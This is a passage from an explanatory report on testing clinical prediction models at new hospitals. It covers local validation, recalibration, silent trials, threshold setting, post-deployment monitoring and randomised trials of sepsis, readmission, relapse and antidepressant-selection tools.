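Green, the department with the best AUC, also had the largest share of false alarms among its alerts. The likely reason is low prevalence, which also ruined the relapse score at Hospital B. Green has no hospital attached, so it probably sees less sepsis. At a threshold where 20% of its alerts were correct, Green would have caught only 27% of its sepsis cases, while the other departments could have caught a much larger share of theirs.

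Three choices probably helped the model transfer. Valan and colleagues defined sepsis by a blood culture order and measurements that any emergency department takes, rather than by billing codes. They checked only the first 36 hours, which avoided the long, complicated hospital stays in which sepsis is hardest to recognise. They also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival.

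The study doesn't show whether the alerts would have given doctors new information. The definition of sepsis includes blood cultures, so staff already suspected infection in every septic patient by the time the patient met it. At the 60% threshold, the average warning came 3.4 to 4.9 hours before that point, but the study didn't measure whether it came before staff had begun to act. After Kamran's results, a buyer would most want that comparison. The test was also retrospective, and Duke's own team led it.

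### One symptom, several causes

Hospital C had 80 relapses where the score predicted 150. That ratio alone isn't enough to identify the cause, and a remedy for the wrong cause can harm patients.

| Possible cause | How Hospital C could check | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Its patients relapse less often, for reasons outside the record | Notes confirm the 80 relapses, and the score overestimates risk at every level | Lower the predicted risks |
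| Its blood analyser gives higher readings than Hospital A's | Both laboratories test the same samples | Convert the results |
| It counts a relapse only when a patient is readmitted | Notes show relapses that the count missed | Recount by Hospital A's definition and test again |
| It already gives its high-risk patients stronger treatment | The overestimate is concentrated in those patients | Keep treating them |

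If Hospital C has recorded only half its relapses and lowers every patient's predicted risk as a result, the model will no longer flag patients who need the drug. The model's statistics would look better, because the adjusted scores would match the faulty relapse count.

Butler and colleagues propose that developers draw a causal diagram before choosing a remedy. The diagram has a circle for each variable, a square for the provider, and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Arrows also run from the square to every variable that changes between providers. For the relapse score, an arrow runs from the square to the blood result if the analyser differs, to the recorded relapse if providers count relapses differently, and to the treatment if the protocol differs.

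The usual statistical terms describe changes in the inputs, in the outcome rate, or in the relation between them. Several of the possible causes at Hospital C would change that relation, so these terms can't tell them apart. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Its investigators see that the inputs differ and apply a standard correction, giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it doesn't help. The model fails because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be calibrated.

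That case is invented, and a diagram's accuracy depends on the knowledge used to draw it. Singh and colleagues tried to infer a diagram from the data, using an algorithm that works out which variables could influence which. The results suggested that some of the differences between hospitals arose through patients' race. But race in a health record may stand for income, access to care or the way staff treat people, and the algorithm can't distinguish between these. To draw the arrows correctly, a hospital has to ask the people who run its laboratory, code its diagnoses and treat its patients.

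## Testing and adjusting the model at the provider that will use it

Suppose Hospital B wants to use the relapse score. About 5% of its patients relapse within a year, compared with 15% at Hospital A, and it does not yet give anyone the add-on drug. Results from other hospitals can help it decide whether the score is worth trying, but it has to test the score on its own patients to find out whether it works for them. This is called local validation.

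### Deciding in advance what stops the project

Hospital B should write down what would end the project before anyone sees a result. By the time the results arrive, staff will have spent months on the work, and it is easy to find reasons why a disappointing figure doesn't count. Its rule might say that it will drop the score if:

- more than 5% of patients lack one of the inputs on the day treatment starts;
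- the net benefit at the 20% threshold, after any adjustment, is less than 0.005 above that of present practice;
- the score misses a much larger share of relapses in one group of patients than in the others, with the groups and the margin fixed beforehand;
- the clinic can't see flagged patients within a week.

These numbers are judgements, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones. For every 1,000 patients, a net benefit of 0.005 is equivalent to treating five more who would otherwise relapse, without treating anyone needlessly.

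The rule should also specify which failures allow a second attempt. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual responses to a poor local result: recalibrate the model, change the threshold or the target patients, test again, or postpone. Each is legitimate, but a hospital that is allowed to repeat them without limit will eventually get a good result by chance.

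### Mapping the data

Next, Hospital B has to find a local equivalent for every input, in the same unit and from the same point in a patient's care. Mismatched inputs cause many of the failures at new providers. As a simple check, Hospital A can send the records of 20 invented patients with the scores the model should give them. If Hospital B's installation gives any of them a different score, someone has to find out why before the work continues.

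Providers also need to check how they identify the outcome in their data. While preparing to test Epic's sepsis model in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues read 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their database queries identified sepsis correctly.

### Testing on recent records

Hospital B then runs the unchanged score on its own past patients. It should use the most recent patients who have completed a year of follow-up, and calculate each score from the record as it stood on the day treatment began. Including earlier patients adds relapses, but the hospital treated those patients differently. In a test of 1,000 patients, about 50 will have relapsed, while the score will have predicted about 140.

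The relapse score makes one prediction per patient, so it is simple to test. Ward models make a new prediction every few minutes, and the result depends heavily on which predictions are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the standard version of Epic's second sepsis model silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. When they counted one prediction per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts per true one, when they judged the predictions hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

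The first method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, so there was little time for a false alarm.

Test results from other hospitals also depend on the evaluation method. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied an American model to 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. The model's AUC was 0.67 when every hourly prediction counted and 0.61 when only the prediction six hours before sepsis onset counted. Before testing a model, a hospital should therefore choose the method that best matches how staff will see the alerts.

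### Unchanged, recalibrated, refitted or new

If the unchanged score does badly, Hospital B has three ways to adapt or replace it.

| Choice | What changes | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged | Nothing | Enough events to test it; 100 relapses fix the observed-to-expected ratio to within about 20% |
| Recalibrate | One or two numbers that convert old risks into new ones | Similar to the test, though more if the spread of the risks is also wrong |
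| Refit | The weight of every input | About as much as the original developers needed |
| Build a new model | The inputs and the method as well | At least as much as refitting |

Recalibration needs little data because it corrects only the size of the predicted risks and keeps the order in which the model ranks patients. Refitting estimates the whole model again, so it can overfit badly at a small site. With 40 predictors and 50 relapses, Hospital B would have about one relapse per predictor. Riley and colleagues' simulated regression needed 456 women for nine predictors, and boosted trees still did poorly with that number. As a compromise, Hospital B could start from Hospital A's weights and let local data change them only a little. Whichever method it chooses, Hospital B has to test the adjusted model on patients it didn't use for the adjustment, or use cross-validation.

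Recalibration is the right choice for Hospital B if the frequency of relapse is the only thing that differs between the two hospitals. One number, added to the logarithm of each patient's predicted odds (the log-odds), then corrects all the risks:

> shift in log-odds = ln[(0.05/0.95)/(0.15/0.85)] = ln(0.298) = −1.21

An old score of 40%, for example, has log-odds of −0.41. Adding −1.21 gives −1.62, a risk of about 17%. The same step turns an old score of 20% into a risk of about 7% and an old score of 46% into a risk of about 20%, so the cut-off on the old score has to move to 46%.

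| Old score | Recalibrated risk at Hospital B |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 46% | 20% |
| 70% | 41% |

With the old cut-off, Hospital B would have treated nearly 270 of every 1,000 patients, only 30 of whom would otherwise have relapsed. With the new one, it would treat about 40, of whom up to ten would otherwise have relapsed. This estimate uses results from Hospital A, where a fifth of the patients who relapsed had scores of 40% or more, as did 3.5% of the others. The net benefit rises from −0.029 to roughly 0.002, so using the score would no longer do more harm than good. Although the recalibration worked as intended, the project should stop, because 0.002 is below the 0.005 that Hospital B required and the other 40 or so patients who relapse would still go without the drug.

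The shift is also an estimate. With 50 relapses, its standard error is about 0.15, so the correct cut-off could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 53%. For a hospital with 200 patients and ten relapses, the range would be 30% to 62%.

### Retraining a model in Leiden

de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, compared recalibration with retraining in practice. They studied Pacmed Critical, a program certified for use in the European Union that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. It estimates the chance that the patient will return there or die within seven days. Its developers built it with data from a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUC was 0.78.

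De Hond and colleagues tested it at the university hospital in Leiden, using 10,052 admissions from 2011 to 2019, of which 577 (5.7%) ended in readmission or death. Leiden used different record software, so they first matched the two hospitals' inputs and left out any inputs whose quality they couldn't guarantee. They measured performance on patients from 2018 and 2019.

| Model | AUC in Leiden, 2018–2019 |
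|---|---|
| Original Amsterdam model | 0.72 |
| Retrained on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 | 0.79 |
| Retrained on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2017 | 0.79 |
| Retrained on all Leiden patients, with cross-validation | 0.79 |

Before recalibration, the models built on Leiden data predicted risks that were too extreme and, on average, too low. De Hond and colleagues corrected the risks with isotonic regression, which sorts patients by score and fits a step function to the observed frequencies that never decreases as the score rises. After recalibration, the calibration slope was close to 1 for every model, including the original. The original model's AUC was still 0.72, because recalibration can't improve how a model ranks patients.

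The practical gain from retraining was modest. At a 10% threshold, net benefit rose from about 0.010 to 0.015, or five more correctly identified patients per 1,000. At 20%, it rose from 0.002 to 0.005. The Leiden model also included extra inputs on the severity of illness and the medical specialty, and the study can't show how much of the gain came from those. Two of the study's authors received funding from Pacmed, the company behind the program.

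The Leiden result is encouraging for large hospitals, since five years of local records were enough to restore the original accuracy. It is less useful to a hospital that would need 20 years to collect as many events.

### The silent trial

A model that passes testing on old records can still fail on live data. For example, a record may date a blood result Monday, when the model needed it, even though the laboratory released it on Tuesday. A silent trial can expose such faults because the software scores each patient from the data available at that moment. Analysts later compare the scores, which are hidden from clinicians, with what happened.

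Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial of a model that looks for blocked kidneys in ultrasound images. According to *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery*, the model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the first silent test. The trial exposed this failure before doctors used the model. After the team fixed the problems, the AUC was 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

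The length of a silent trial depends on how long the outcome takes to observe. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of silent running at a London children's hospital, which was long enough to compare predicted and actual stays month by month for 1,052 admissions. Counting relapses takes a year of follow-up, so a full silent trial of the relapse score would last at least two years if Hospital B needed a year's intake of patients. A sensible compromise is to check the live inputs and the number of flags for three months and use past records to assess accuracy.

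Silent running can't show that patients do better, because nobody acts on the model's output. It is also a weak test of a model that selects treatments, because doctors still choose every drug and the trial can't show whether the model's choices would have been better. It is still worthwhile for other checks. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends recording how often inputs are missing, how long the model takes, and how often it is run on patients whom its evidence doesn't cover.

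There is no formal guidance on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a review that found wide variation in how researchers conduct these trials and what they measure.

### A sepsis model trained and tested in Massachusetts

Dutta and colleagues' test of Epic's second sepsis model is a good example of the whole sequence at a large provider. Epic fixed the model's design. The team matched its inputs to local data and trained it on about 250,000 visits to their health system from the first five months of 2023. The model then ran silently at nine hospitals from March to August 2024, producing a score every 15 minutes.

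The AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition slightly exceeded the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported from its own three sites. At a score of 9, the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of patients without sepsis. The alerts were much less impressive than the AUC because only 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

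Only 6.8% of flagged patients had sepsis under SEP-1, the definition that gave the highest AUC, because fewer patients meet it. Under the public health definition, the share was 5.9%, and the median warning was 1.4 hours. A hospital that chose the definition with the best AUC would therefore have had more false alarms.

The study also repeated Kamran's check on whether a model only flags sepsis that staff already suspect. Counting only predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics or blood cultures made little difference, but counting only those made before the first lactate test lowered the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which seems too generous given the lactate result. Even so, the model did much better than its predecessor had at Michigan.

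### Checking each group of patients

A model can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. In Leiden, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.79 among surgical patients, who made up nearly 80% of the total, but 0.62 among internal medicine patients. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the same alert threshold caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and 35% in patients under 34. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

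Miss rates and false alarms at the chosen threshold are more informative here than the AUC, which was higher in the younger group (0.87 against 0.75). A hospital that compared only AUCs would have concluded that the model worked better for younger patients, although it missed most of their sepsis cases.

Small numbers limit these checks. Only 54 cases of sepsis occurred among the patients under 34, and the confidence interval for internal medicine in Leiden runs from 0.44 to 0.79. A group that makes up a fifth of Hospital B's patients will have about ten relapses in the test, enough to reveal very poor performance but not a moderate gap. The hospital should still name the groups in advance and report the uncertainty, and it can pool results with similar hospitals. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, research ethics boards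 require such checks for a silent evaluation.

### Setting the threshold

The harm of a false alarm sets the lowest acceptable threshold, and limited staff may require a higher one. Hospital A chose 20% because it judged one needless treatment to be a quarter as bad as one missed relapse. If the model flags 300 patients but the clinic can supervise only 200 on the drug, the hospital should treat the 200 with the highest scores or hire more staff. If the clinic can supervise 400, the hospital should still treat only the 300, because by its own judgment the drug would do the other 100 more harm than good.

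The extra work that alerts create for staff is part of their harm. At a score of 9, Dutta and colleagues' model flagged 21.2% of 198,494 visits, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 had sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to assess each flagged patient, the assessments would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day. The cut-off of 9 came from giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight, without considering this workload. Because only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, equal weighting treats one missed case as being as bad as about 33 false alarms. A hospital might accept that ratio, but it should choose it on clinical grounds.

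Hospitals can't copy one another's thresholds either. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold at which Epic's second model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems. It was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed far more cases with Emory's threshold, even though both had tuned the model to their own patients.

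Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on their staff. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should include the muting in its silent trial.

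### Should local validation replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose making "recurring local validation" the main test. Before using a model, each site would test it on the site's own historical data, run it silently (without showing its output to clinicians), and fine-tune it on the data from the silent phase. The site would then repeat the test for as long as the model stays in use. Software companies already monitor and update their models in this way.

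Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where doctors will use the model. A company may sell one model to hundreds of hospitals, and good results at two or three of them are poor evidence about the rest. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as the timing of orders, so Youssef and colleagues would question how a model that predicts readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

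They go further in a longer preprint, *All models are local* (2023). They accept that external validation builds confidence for a well-defined population but write that it "may not even be necessary". They also reject the idea that a hospital could skip its own test because someone had validated the model on similar patients. Nobody had a validated measure of similarity, and two hospitals with similar patients can have different equipment and routines. Azizmalayeri and colleagues have since proposed such a measure, but it can't detect unrecorded differences in treatment.

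The evidence for local testing is strong. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* covers a meta-analysis of 22 studies at 34 sites. Epic's sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, and Epic's tools consistently performed worse than the company had reported. The researchers called for local validation and customisation. Epic replied that it already advises this and that most of the studies examined older models.

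The evidence for dropping external validation is much weaker, mainly because of small hospitals. Dutta and colleagues' health system includes two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months, with 102 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 19 under SEP-1. They had a locally trained model only because larger hospitals in the same system supplied most of the data. An independent hospital of that size couldn't train one and would struggle to check a model's calibration. *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues' account of their project, says that a site also needs people with AI expertise, a way to store the data and the model, and a senior clinician who can raise money.

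Youssef and colleagues answer that even a small amount of local data can help to adapt a model. That may be true, but a small site that uses all its cases for fine-tuning has none left to test whether it helped. Ploddi and colleagues mention the option of adding data from a larger population, but the site would then be relying on other hospitals' patients again.

Knowing a model's range of results elsewhere also helps a hospital of any size. Wong and colleagues found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the tuned Epic model, so a fifth hospital that tunes it and gets 0.70 should suspect an error in its own data before it suspects a fault in the model. A hospital with no outside results couldn't tell a data error from a faulty model, or judge beforehand whether a silent trial was worth the expense. Without outside tests, hundreds of hospitals might each have to discover the same fault for themselves.

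Local validation has drawbacks. De Hond and colleagues warn that highly tailored models take a lot of labour to develop and maintain. Ploddi and colleagues would prefer developers to build models that transfer well from the start, which would save some of that work. Youssef and colleagues overstate what local validation can do when they write that it can robustly assess clinical usefulness. A silent trial can't measure usefulness, and once staff act on the model, measuring it requires a comparison with care that doesn't use the model.

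Local and external validation overlap, because one hospital's local validation, if published, is external validation for every other hospital. A reasonable rule is to use outside results to choose which models to try, and to put a model into routine use only after a local test.

### Monitoring from the first day

Monitoring has to be ready when the model goes live, because the figures from the silent trial are the baseline for everything that follows. Suppose Hospital A puts the relapse score into routine use and starts 1,000 patients a year on maintenance treatment. Its plan might look like this, with limits that another hospital could set differently:

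| What the hospital tracks | How soon a fault would show | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs, and the average of each input | Days | Missing values double, or an average leaves the range seen in the silent trial |
| Number of flagged patients | A month or two | Fewer than 17 or more than 33 in a month |
| How often doctors overrule the score | A few months | They overrule more than a quarter of flags |
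| Serious side effects of the drug | Months | More than the hospital's claim allows |
| Relapses, by patient group and by treatment | A year or more | Untreated patients relapse clearly more or less often than predicted |

The limits on the number of flagged patients allow for chance variation. Hospital A expects about 25 flags a month, and if nothing changes, the count will fall between 17 and 33 in about 95% of months. Narrower limits would more often send staff looking for faults that don't exist. Monitoring the inputs matters most for the relapse score, because a faulty laboratory feed could affect a year's patients before anyone counted their relapses. For sepsis, the outcome comes within hours or days, so Dutta and colleagues could calculate the AUC every week. They found no decline, but their test ended in August and did not include a winter.

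A review of the model needs someone in charge who has the authority to switch it off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 literature review, found many descriptions of how hospitals should assign that responsibility and retire models, but little direct evidence of how they do it.

The last row of the table separates patients by treatment because a successful tool damages its own statistics. Here is what Hospital A's monitoring data would show for 1,000 patients if every flagged patient took the drug:

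| | No drug | Drug prevents a third of relapses | Drug prevents every relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapses among the 300 flagged | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Relapses among the other 700 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of flagged patients who relapse | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The better the drug works, the worse the score appears. With a perfect drug, the score would seem to rank patients worse than chance, even though it had identified 90 people who would have relapsed without the drug.

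Taking these figures at face value could harm patients. Suppose a patient has a 25% risk of relapse, which the drug lowers to about 17%. If an analyst recalibrated the score on treated patients, it would give similar patients a risk of 17%. The next such patient would fall below the 20% cut-off, go without the drug, and face the full 25% risk.

Poursoltan and colleagues therefore advise hospitals not to assume that every drop in performance means the model is out of date. The drop may come from the treatment, a change in the patients or a change in how staff work. Hospital A can check the score's calibration among unflagged patients, who don't take the drug, but this check doesn't cover high scores. It can also compare patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Patients with scores of 19% and 21% are nearly alike, except that doctors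 offer the drug only to those at 21%, so a sudden drop in relapses at 20% would be evidence that the drug works.

If the review finds that the score is out of date, Hospital A should run the updated version silently alongside the old one before switching. It should also check whether the rules on changing an authorised model allow the update.

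## Showing in trials that patients do better

Even if the relapse score passes every local test at Hospital A, nobody will know yet whether patients relapse less often when doctors use it. The direct way to find out is a randomised trial, and several well-validated models have failed to show a benefit in one.

### Why an accurate model may not help

A model helps patients only if clinicians act on its output, and they may not. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 trials of AI tools that affected patients' care. In one trial, the software identified people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, who had a high risk of stroke. But doctors did not prescribe more anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent such strokes.

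In other cases clinicians already do what the model would recommend, or they lack the means to do it. The GRACE score, an older risk formula that doesn't use machine learning, may be an example. It estimates how much danger a patient with a heart attack or threatened heart attack is in. Researchers have validated it in many populations, it ranks patients better than competing scores, and international guidelines recommend it. In Australia, the AGRIS trial tested its use on 2,318 patients, and the researchers stopped the trial early because using the score wasn't working.

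*Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital* (Gale, Stocken and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, larger trial in England. The researchers randomised 42 hospitals, grouped into 38 clusters, either to manage patients by the score or to carry on as before, and enrolled 3,050 patients. Hospitals using the score delivered 77.3% of the care that guidelines recommend, compared with 75.3% in the others. Within a year, 34.0% of patients in the hospitals using the score had died of heart disease, had another heart attack, developed heart failure or returned to hospital with heart trouble, compared with 36.2% in the others. Chance could easily explain both differences.

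Nearly all patients in both groups were already getting basic drugs such as aspirin, so the score could do little to improve drug treatment. It should have helped most with the high-risk patients who needed an X-ray of the heart's arteries within 24 hours. Only 12.9% of them got one in time at hospitals using the score, compared with 11.9% at the other hospitals. A shortage of staff or equipment would explain this, but the trial did not test that. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the score, since the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 32% in the rate of these events.

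### When a prediction makes itself true

A model can harm patients by leading doctors to withhold care that works. Van Amsterdam gives a hypothetical example involving palliative radiotherapy, which relieves symptoms in people with incurable cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it builds an accurate model of six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for those likely to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

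A hypothetical example shows why nobody would notice. Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone with radiotherapy, which extends survival only in patients with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides who is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Alive at six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| The model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

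If twenty more people die within six months, the model seems to have improved, because their deaths widen the gap between the two groups and make the groups easier to tell apart.

Van Amsterdam and co-workers proved that this can happen under simple conditions. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If a treatment helps patients with either a good or a poor outlook, and doctors start reserving it for those with a good outlook, the AUC never falls. The model's accuracy on past data has no bearing on whether it does harm, so external validation can't rule out harm.

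They also proved that a model well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions. If 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% had the event before doctors used the model, and 30% still do, then acting on the prediction hasn't changed their outcomes. Stable calibration is therefore the wrong thing for a hospital to require of a model meant to change care.

Their radiotherapy hospital is imaginary, but doctors do ration care this way. In small cell lung cancer, prognostic scores are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the same could happen with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, and the model puts patients who have had a stem-cell transplant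 in that group. Their survival may then fall further because they no longer get ECMO. If better machines made the treatment worthwhile for them, the hospital would never find out.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers retraining a model give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That might stop the error from growing, but it wouldn't show whether withholding treatment had hurt anyone. To learn that, researchers need comparable patients whose doctors did not follow the model.

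### Trial designs and the questions they answer

Researchers can randomise different things, and the choice determines both what they learn and how many patients they need. For an outcome such as relapse, the usual approximate formula is:

> patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected relapse rates in the two arms. The figure 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power, which means the trial has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

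Suppose the add-on drug prevents a fifth of relapses in everyone, so that the rate in flagged patients falls from 30% to 24%.

| What the researchers randomise | Question | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, to score-guided care or to usual care without the drug | Do patients do better when the clinic uses the score? | About 5,900 per arm |
| Flagged patients only, to the drug or no drug | Does the drug help the people the score selects? | About 860 per arm, from some 5,700 scored |
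| All patients, to the drug or no drug | Do flagged patients gain more than the others? | About 6,500 per arm |
| Whole clinics, to use the score or not | Does the clinic as a whole do better with the score? | About 11,700 per arm, in clinics of 100 patients |

A trial comparing guided care with usual care tests the policy directly. Of every 1,000 patients, 150 relapse under usual care and 132 under guided care, because the drug prevents 18 of the 90 relapses among the 300 flagged patients. The formula then gives 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1146)/0.018², or about 5,900 patients per arm. The trial must be this large because 700 of every 1,000 patients get the same care in both arms, which dilutes the six-point benefit among flagged patients to 1.8 points overall.

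This design can also make a benefit of the drug look like a benefit of the score. If Hospital A treated 300 of its 1,000 patients chosen at random, the drug would still prevent nine relapses. Half of the apparent benefit of guided care would therefore come from giving more people an effective drug, and half from choosing them well.

Hospital A's actual claim is that its score does better than doctors who choose 300 patients unaided. Those doctors would prevent 15 relapses per 1,000 patients, so the trial would compare relapse rates of 13.5% and 13.2% and need about 200,000 patients per arm. It could be smaller if doctors recorded their choices before seeing the score and the trial randomised only the patients on whom the two disagreed. If the doctors and the score agree on 200 of their 300 choices, including 60 people who would relapse, a trial in the disputed patients needs about 11,300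 per arm, which is still more than almost any hospital could recruit.

Randomising only flagged patients needs far fewer patients because the score would change the care of everyone in the trial. At Hospital A, which starts about 1,000 patients a year on maintenance treatment, scoring 5,700 people would take nearly six years, but ten such hospitals could do it in seven months. The trial would not show whether the drug works just as well, or better, in the 700 of every 1,000 patients whom the score does not flag. The sample size calculation also assumes that doctors act on the flag. If they ignored it for a quarter of patients, the benefit would shrink from 6 points to 4.5, and the trial would need about 1,550 patients per arm.

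Randomising all patients, flagged or not, lets researchers test for a treatment-by-marker interaction, which any claim about treatment selection depends on. But many low-risk patients then take a drug that will probably do little for them.

Researchers randomise whole wards or clinics when treating patients in one arm could affect the care of patients in the other. For example, a doctor who sees the AI score for some patients may start to judge the others differently. These trials need more patients, because patients at the same clinic resemble each other and each adds less information. The sample size is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures the resemblance. With 100 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.01, the trial has to be almost twice as large.

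Staff also know which arm their clinic is in when they recruit patients, which can make the groups unequal. In the English GRACE trial, 24% of patients at hospitals using the score were at high risk, compared with 32% at the others.

### Depression, the best-tested field

Choosing an antidepressant is a natural test for model-guided care, because many drugs exist, patients respond differently and doctors mostly choose by trial and error. PReDicT, an early trial published in 2021, evaluated an algorithm that used tests of emotional processing and questions about symptoms to identify patients unlikely to respond to their current drug. Researchers randomised 913 patients to guided or usual treatment. After eight weeks, 55.9% of the guided patients and 51.8% of the others had responded, a difference that could be due to chance. Anxiety improved more in the guided group, but that was not the main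 outcome.

The AID-ME trial tested a system that estimates a patient's chance of remission on each of several drugs and combines this with a step-by-step treatment protocol. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression Medication Enhancement (2025)* reports that the researchers randomised 47 clinicians at nine sites. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew which clinicians had the system. The analysis included 61 patients, and 12 of the 42 (28.6%) whose clinicians used the system went into remission, compared with none of the other 19.

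That difference looks large but is fragile. If two of the 19 patients had gone into remission, it would no longer have been statistically significant. The reported test also treats patients as independent, although the trial randomised their clinicians, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The trial cannot separate the AI's effect from the protocol's. Fixed protocols without AI have beaten usual care in most trials that tested them, and the system's AI model had an AUC of only 0.65 on held-out patients.

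PETRUSHKA, the largest recent trial in the field, tested a tool that asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid and suggests three drugs. The tool draws on 130 drug trials with more than 40,000 participants and the records of over 25 million English primary care patients, according to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*. Researchers randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the tool group had stopped their drug, compared with 27% of those in usual care (relative risk 0.62, confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88).

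Staying on a drug does not mean a patient feels better, and the evidence that these patients did is mixed. At 24 weeks, patients whose drug the tool chose reported fewer symptoms of depression than the comparison group, scoring 7.1 against 9.2 on a 27-point questionnaire. But only 129 people in each arm answered, fewer than half of those randomised, and patients knew whether the tool had chosen their drug. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who did not know how the drugs had been chosen found no significant difference at eight or 24 weeks.

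The trial also can't show that personalising the choice caused the benefit. In usual care, 52% of patients got sertraline, while the tool mostly led to mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine. If those drugs are easier to stay on for the average patient, a rule that gave everyone escitalopram might have done as well. Asking patients about side effects may also help by itself. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, said in *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation* (ConsultantLive) that separating these effects would take a much larger factorial trial, which tests each ingredient alone and together with the others. The next study will be double-blind.

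### Heart disease, cancer and drug dosing

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 randomised trials in heart disease, with almost 1.7 million patients. Twenty-two of the trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Most of the benefits were in intermediate steps, such as how quickly staff took a heart scan. Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 trials to have a low risk of bias.

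A few of the trials used AI to shape an individual's treatment. In a trial of 357 patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, software helped doctors choose which small areas of heart tissue to destroy to correct the rhythm. The rate of recurrence over the next year was 70% lower than with the standard procedure. In another trial, of 181 patients, computer modelling helped doctors plan the closure of a pouch in the heart where clots form, but it did not significantly reduce leaks or clots. The largest null result came from a British trial in general practices with 1.55 million patients. Practices that had AI stethoscopes, which detect heart disease, did not diagnose significantly more heart failure than practices without them.

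Trials of AI in cancer care and drug dosing have rarely measured whether patients live longer or feel better. Han and colleagues describe a trial in which AI estimates of cancer patients' risk of death led oncologists to have more conversations about serious illness. They also cite trials in which insulin-dosing systems kept patients' glucose in the target range for longer.

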